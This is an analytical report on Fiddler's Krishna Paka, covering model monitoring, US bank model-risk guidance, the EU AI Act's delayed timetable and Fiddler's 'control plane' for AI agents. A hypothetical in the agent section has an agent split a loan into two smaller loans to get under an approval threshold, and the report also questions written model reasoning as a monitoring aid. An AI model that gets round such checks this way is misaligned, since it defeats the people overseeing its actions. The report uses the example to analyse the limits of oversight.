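Companies had a financial reason to check their models even without a regulator. In oil and gas, Paka said, a single decision could be worth $10 million to $20 million. If checking the model prevented one $10 million mistake in every hundred decisions, the checks would save an average of $100,000 per decision. But an explanation saves money only if someone who reads it recognises the mistake and can still change the decision.

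Paka named banking when asked which industry had surprised him. He had expected banks to be cautious because of regulation, but those Fiddler worked with were using complex kinds of data and deep learning, which relies on large neural networks. They were also setting up teams whose only job was to look for faults in models. He had written about this trend in November 2020, in the blog article "AI in Banking: Rise of the AI Validator".

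By contrast, he saw less AI at insurers than he had expected. He had thought they would use it widely to set premiums because they were less regulated than banks, and he put the difference down to a lack of data. The transcript attributes this answer to the host, but it reads as Paka's reply to a question about insurance. His impression came from companies that were buying or considering Fiddler's software, and he said he wasn't sure it applied to all insurers.

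### Whether US guidance required explainability

Paka said that SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve letter that carried the 2011 guidance, "mandates" explainability for models after deployment. This is an overstatement, because the text is guidance that mostly describes what banks "should" do, and it never uses the word "explainability". Banks still had good reason to follow it, since supervisors used it to assess them.

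The regulators wanted documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, which assumptions it relies on and where it fails. They also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs slightly to see how the output changes. Both help people understand a model in general, but neither requires an explanation of its output for a particular borrower.

Paka was right that the guidance covered models already in use. Banks were expected to monitor these models, compare their forecasts with actual outcomes, and redevelop those that stayed outside acceptable limits. They were also advised to test an adjusted model against the original, much like Paka's champion and challenger. Much of MPM was therefore established practice for banks, and Fiddler could sell them software for work their supervisors already expected.

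On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version still recommends monitoring, and it mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model when its theory is hard to evaluate. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

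The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so the regulatory argument Paka made for loan models in 2021 is weaker for the agent software Fiddler now sells. This could change, because the OCC plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

Bank supervisors also give less weight to reputation than they did. The 2011 guidance listed damage to a bank's reputation among the possible results of a bad model. Its original cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), now carries a notice that the Fed's examinations have not covered reputational risk since June 2025. A bank may still worry about bad publicity for its own reasons.

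### The EU's proposal and the law that followed

In July 2021, Paka interpreted the European Union's proposed AI law in Fiddler's article *EU Mandates Explainability and Monitoring in Proposed GDPR of AI*. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law. The article said clearly that the proposal could still change, though the headline made it sound like settled law.

He described four levels of risk. The EU would ban some uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour, and place new duties on high-risk ones, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Chatbots would have to meet transparency rules, and most other systems, such as spam filters, would face no new requirements.

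For high-risk systems, Paka concentrated on transparency, monitoring and record-keeping. He thought a rejected loan applicant should learn how the lender reached its decision and what might improve their chances. To show why monitoring mattered, he described a recruitment model trained mostly on people who had jobs. After a recession, many more applicants would be unemployed, and the model would become less accurate.

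The article first says that companies will need to log every prediction, and later that a sample may be enough. The difference matters to applicants because a bank that keeps a random 10% of its predictions has only a one-in-ten chance of being able to reproduce the one behind a particular complaint. The passage Paka quoted from the proposal called for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which doesn't specify whether a sample is enough.

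The EU AI Act, which took the same broad approach, entered into force on August 1, 2024. A week later, Paka and Karen He described it in Fiddler's *The EU AI Act*, which gave August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. The EU has since postponed the part that mattered most to Paka's argument. According to the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the law was harder to follow than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

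National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses for which rules were postponed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* covers the duties that were not postponed, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes a new ban.

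| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring, and duties for general-purpose AI models | Already in force |
| Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes | Since August 2, 2026, with a limited exception |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Since December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment | From December 2, 2027 |
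| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | From August 2, 2028 |

In December 2026, therefore, the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to a bank's loan model. They will start to apply nearly six and a half years after Paka's article. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them significantly. The AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, so Paka's headline was partly right about where the law was going.

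The 2026 amendment may also help with the bias checks in MPM. A bank can't easily compare its treatment of ethnic groups if it isn't allowed to use data on ethnicity. The amendment lets more companies process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

### From monitoring models to controlling agents

Fiddler lists thirteen articles by Paka in the predictive AI section of its blog, eleven of them published between September 2019 and July 2021. In the earliest, he welcomed regulation of AI. In 2020 he wrote about drift and "The Rise of ML Monitoring", so he was arguing for monitoring before Fiddler used the term MPM.

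The 2024 article reuses much of the 2021 one, including the recruitment example, and adds large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Paka and He concede that explaining these models is an unsolved research problem. They suggest having a model write out its reasoning and scoring its answers for unsupported claims. The scores could help a company catch errors, but the written reasoning is a less certain guide to why a model gave an answer. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found early promise in monitoring this reasoning but called for more work.

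The larger change came in January 2026, when Fiddler announced its $30 million investment, bringing its total funding to $100 million. Gade and Paka signed the announcement together, though it is written in Gade's voice, so it is hard to tell which ideas were Paka's. They argue that seeing what an agent does is not enough, because a company can have perfect records of an agent leaking private data. They want four kinds of control:

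- traces of what the agent decided and did
- rules that the software enforces while the agent is working
- evaluations that people check for accuracy over time, particularly when one AI model grades another
- limits on cost, since an agent can keep retrying a task and calling other models

In 2021, Paka's main correction was to retrain the model after something had gone wrong. Enforced rules can instead stop an action before it happens. Suppose a bank tells its agent to get a loan officer's approval for any loan above $20,000. If the agent tries to issue a $30,000 loan, the software holds the request. But if the agent issues two $15,000 loans to the same customer, both will go through unless the rule covers the customer's total borrowing.

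Gade and Paka also want more detailed records that include the information an agent gathered, the rules that applied, any exceptions, and why the software allowed an action. This would help an auditor, but the software's reason for allowing an action is different from the agent's reason for choosing it.

Gade and Paka still want much of what the 2021 approach called for, including continuous monitoring, auditable records and a way to act on the findings. They also return to the control comparison, calling observability a system's senses and control its nervous system.

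Paka continued the argument in a February 2026 article on Fiddler's blog about the "observability gap" in autonomous assistants such as OpenClaw. He was also scheduled to give a half-hour talk that April, *The control plane for autonomous AI* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2026). According to the abstract, many companies use agents without clear oversight and discover the risks only after something goes wrong, and the recommended remedy is a control plane.

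HumanX's *The Control Plane for Autonomous AI* (2026), for a session a week earlier, has almost the same abstract, so this was probably Fiddler's standard pitch. The abstract also says the control plane's rules will "ensure" agents operate safely, but the example of the two loans shows why that claim is too strong.

### How independent research bears on the case

Paka's company sells what he recommends. He ends his 2021 article by directing readers to Fiddler's MPM and invites them to contact the company in the 2024 one, and the January 2026 announcement offers a demonstration. On its product page, *AI Control Plane*, Fiddler promises customers they can "Control Every Outcome".

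Rao and colleagues support his basic argument. Tests before release take place in controlled conditions that can't reproduce everything that happens in use, and AI systems may give different outputs for the same input. They conclude that companies need monitoring to confirm that a system still works, track drift and notice unexpected effects. Their workshops drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Some of the experts came from companies that build or use AI, so they had interests of their own, but they were not all selling monitoring software.

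The research offers less support for buying a single product to handle monitoring. Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring tools, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial ones. Useful measures vary so much between uses that they are hard to build into a general platform. Logs are often scattered across systems. Fiddler wants to solve this problem, but it also makes the company's software harder to install properly. Monitoring can be expensive, needs skilled staff and may expose private information.

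Participants also asked how far anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance. Fiddler's software doesn't remove that concern, because the customer still decides what to measure and when to raise an alarm. The 2011 banking guidance recommended that models be reviewed by people with no stake in their approval. The separate validation teams Paka describes at banks fit that advice, but a company can buy monitoring software without setting up such a team.

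Rao and colleagues collected expert views and published work, but did not measure whether companies that monitor their systems have fewer failures. Paka did not offer such a comparison either. A customer could test part of the claim by corrupting one input in a copy of its data, then checking how quickly the software raises an alarm and whether it identifies the right input.
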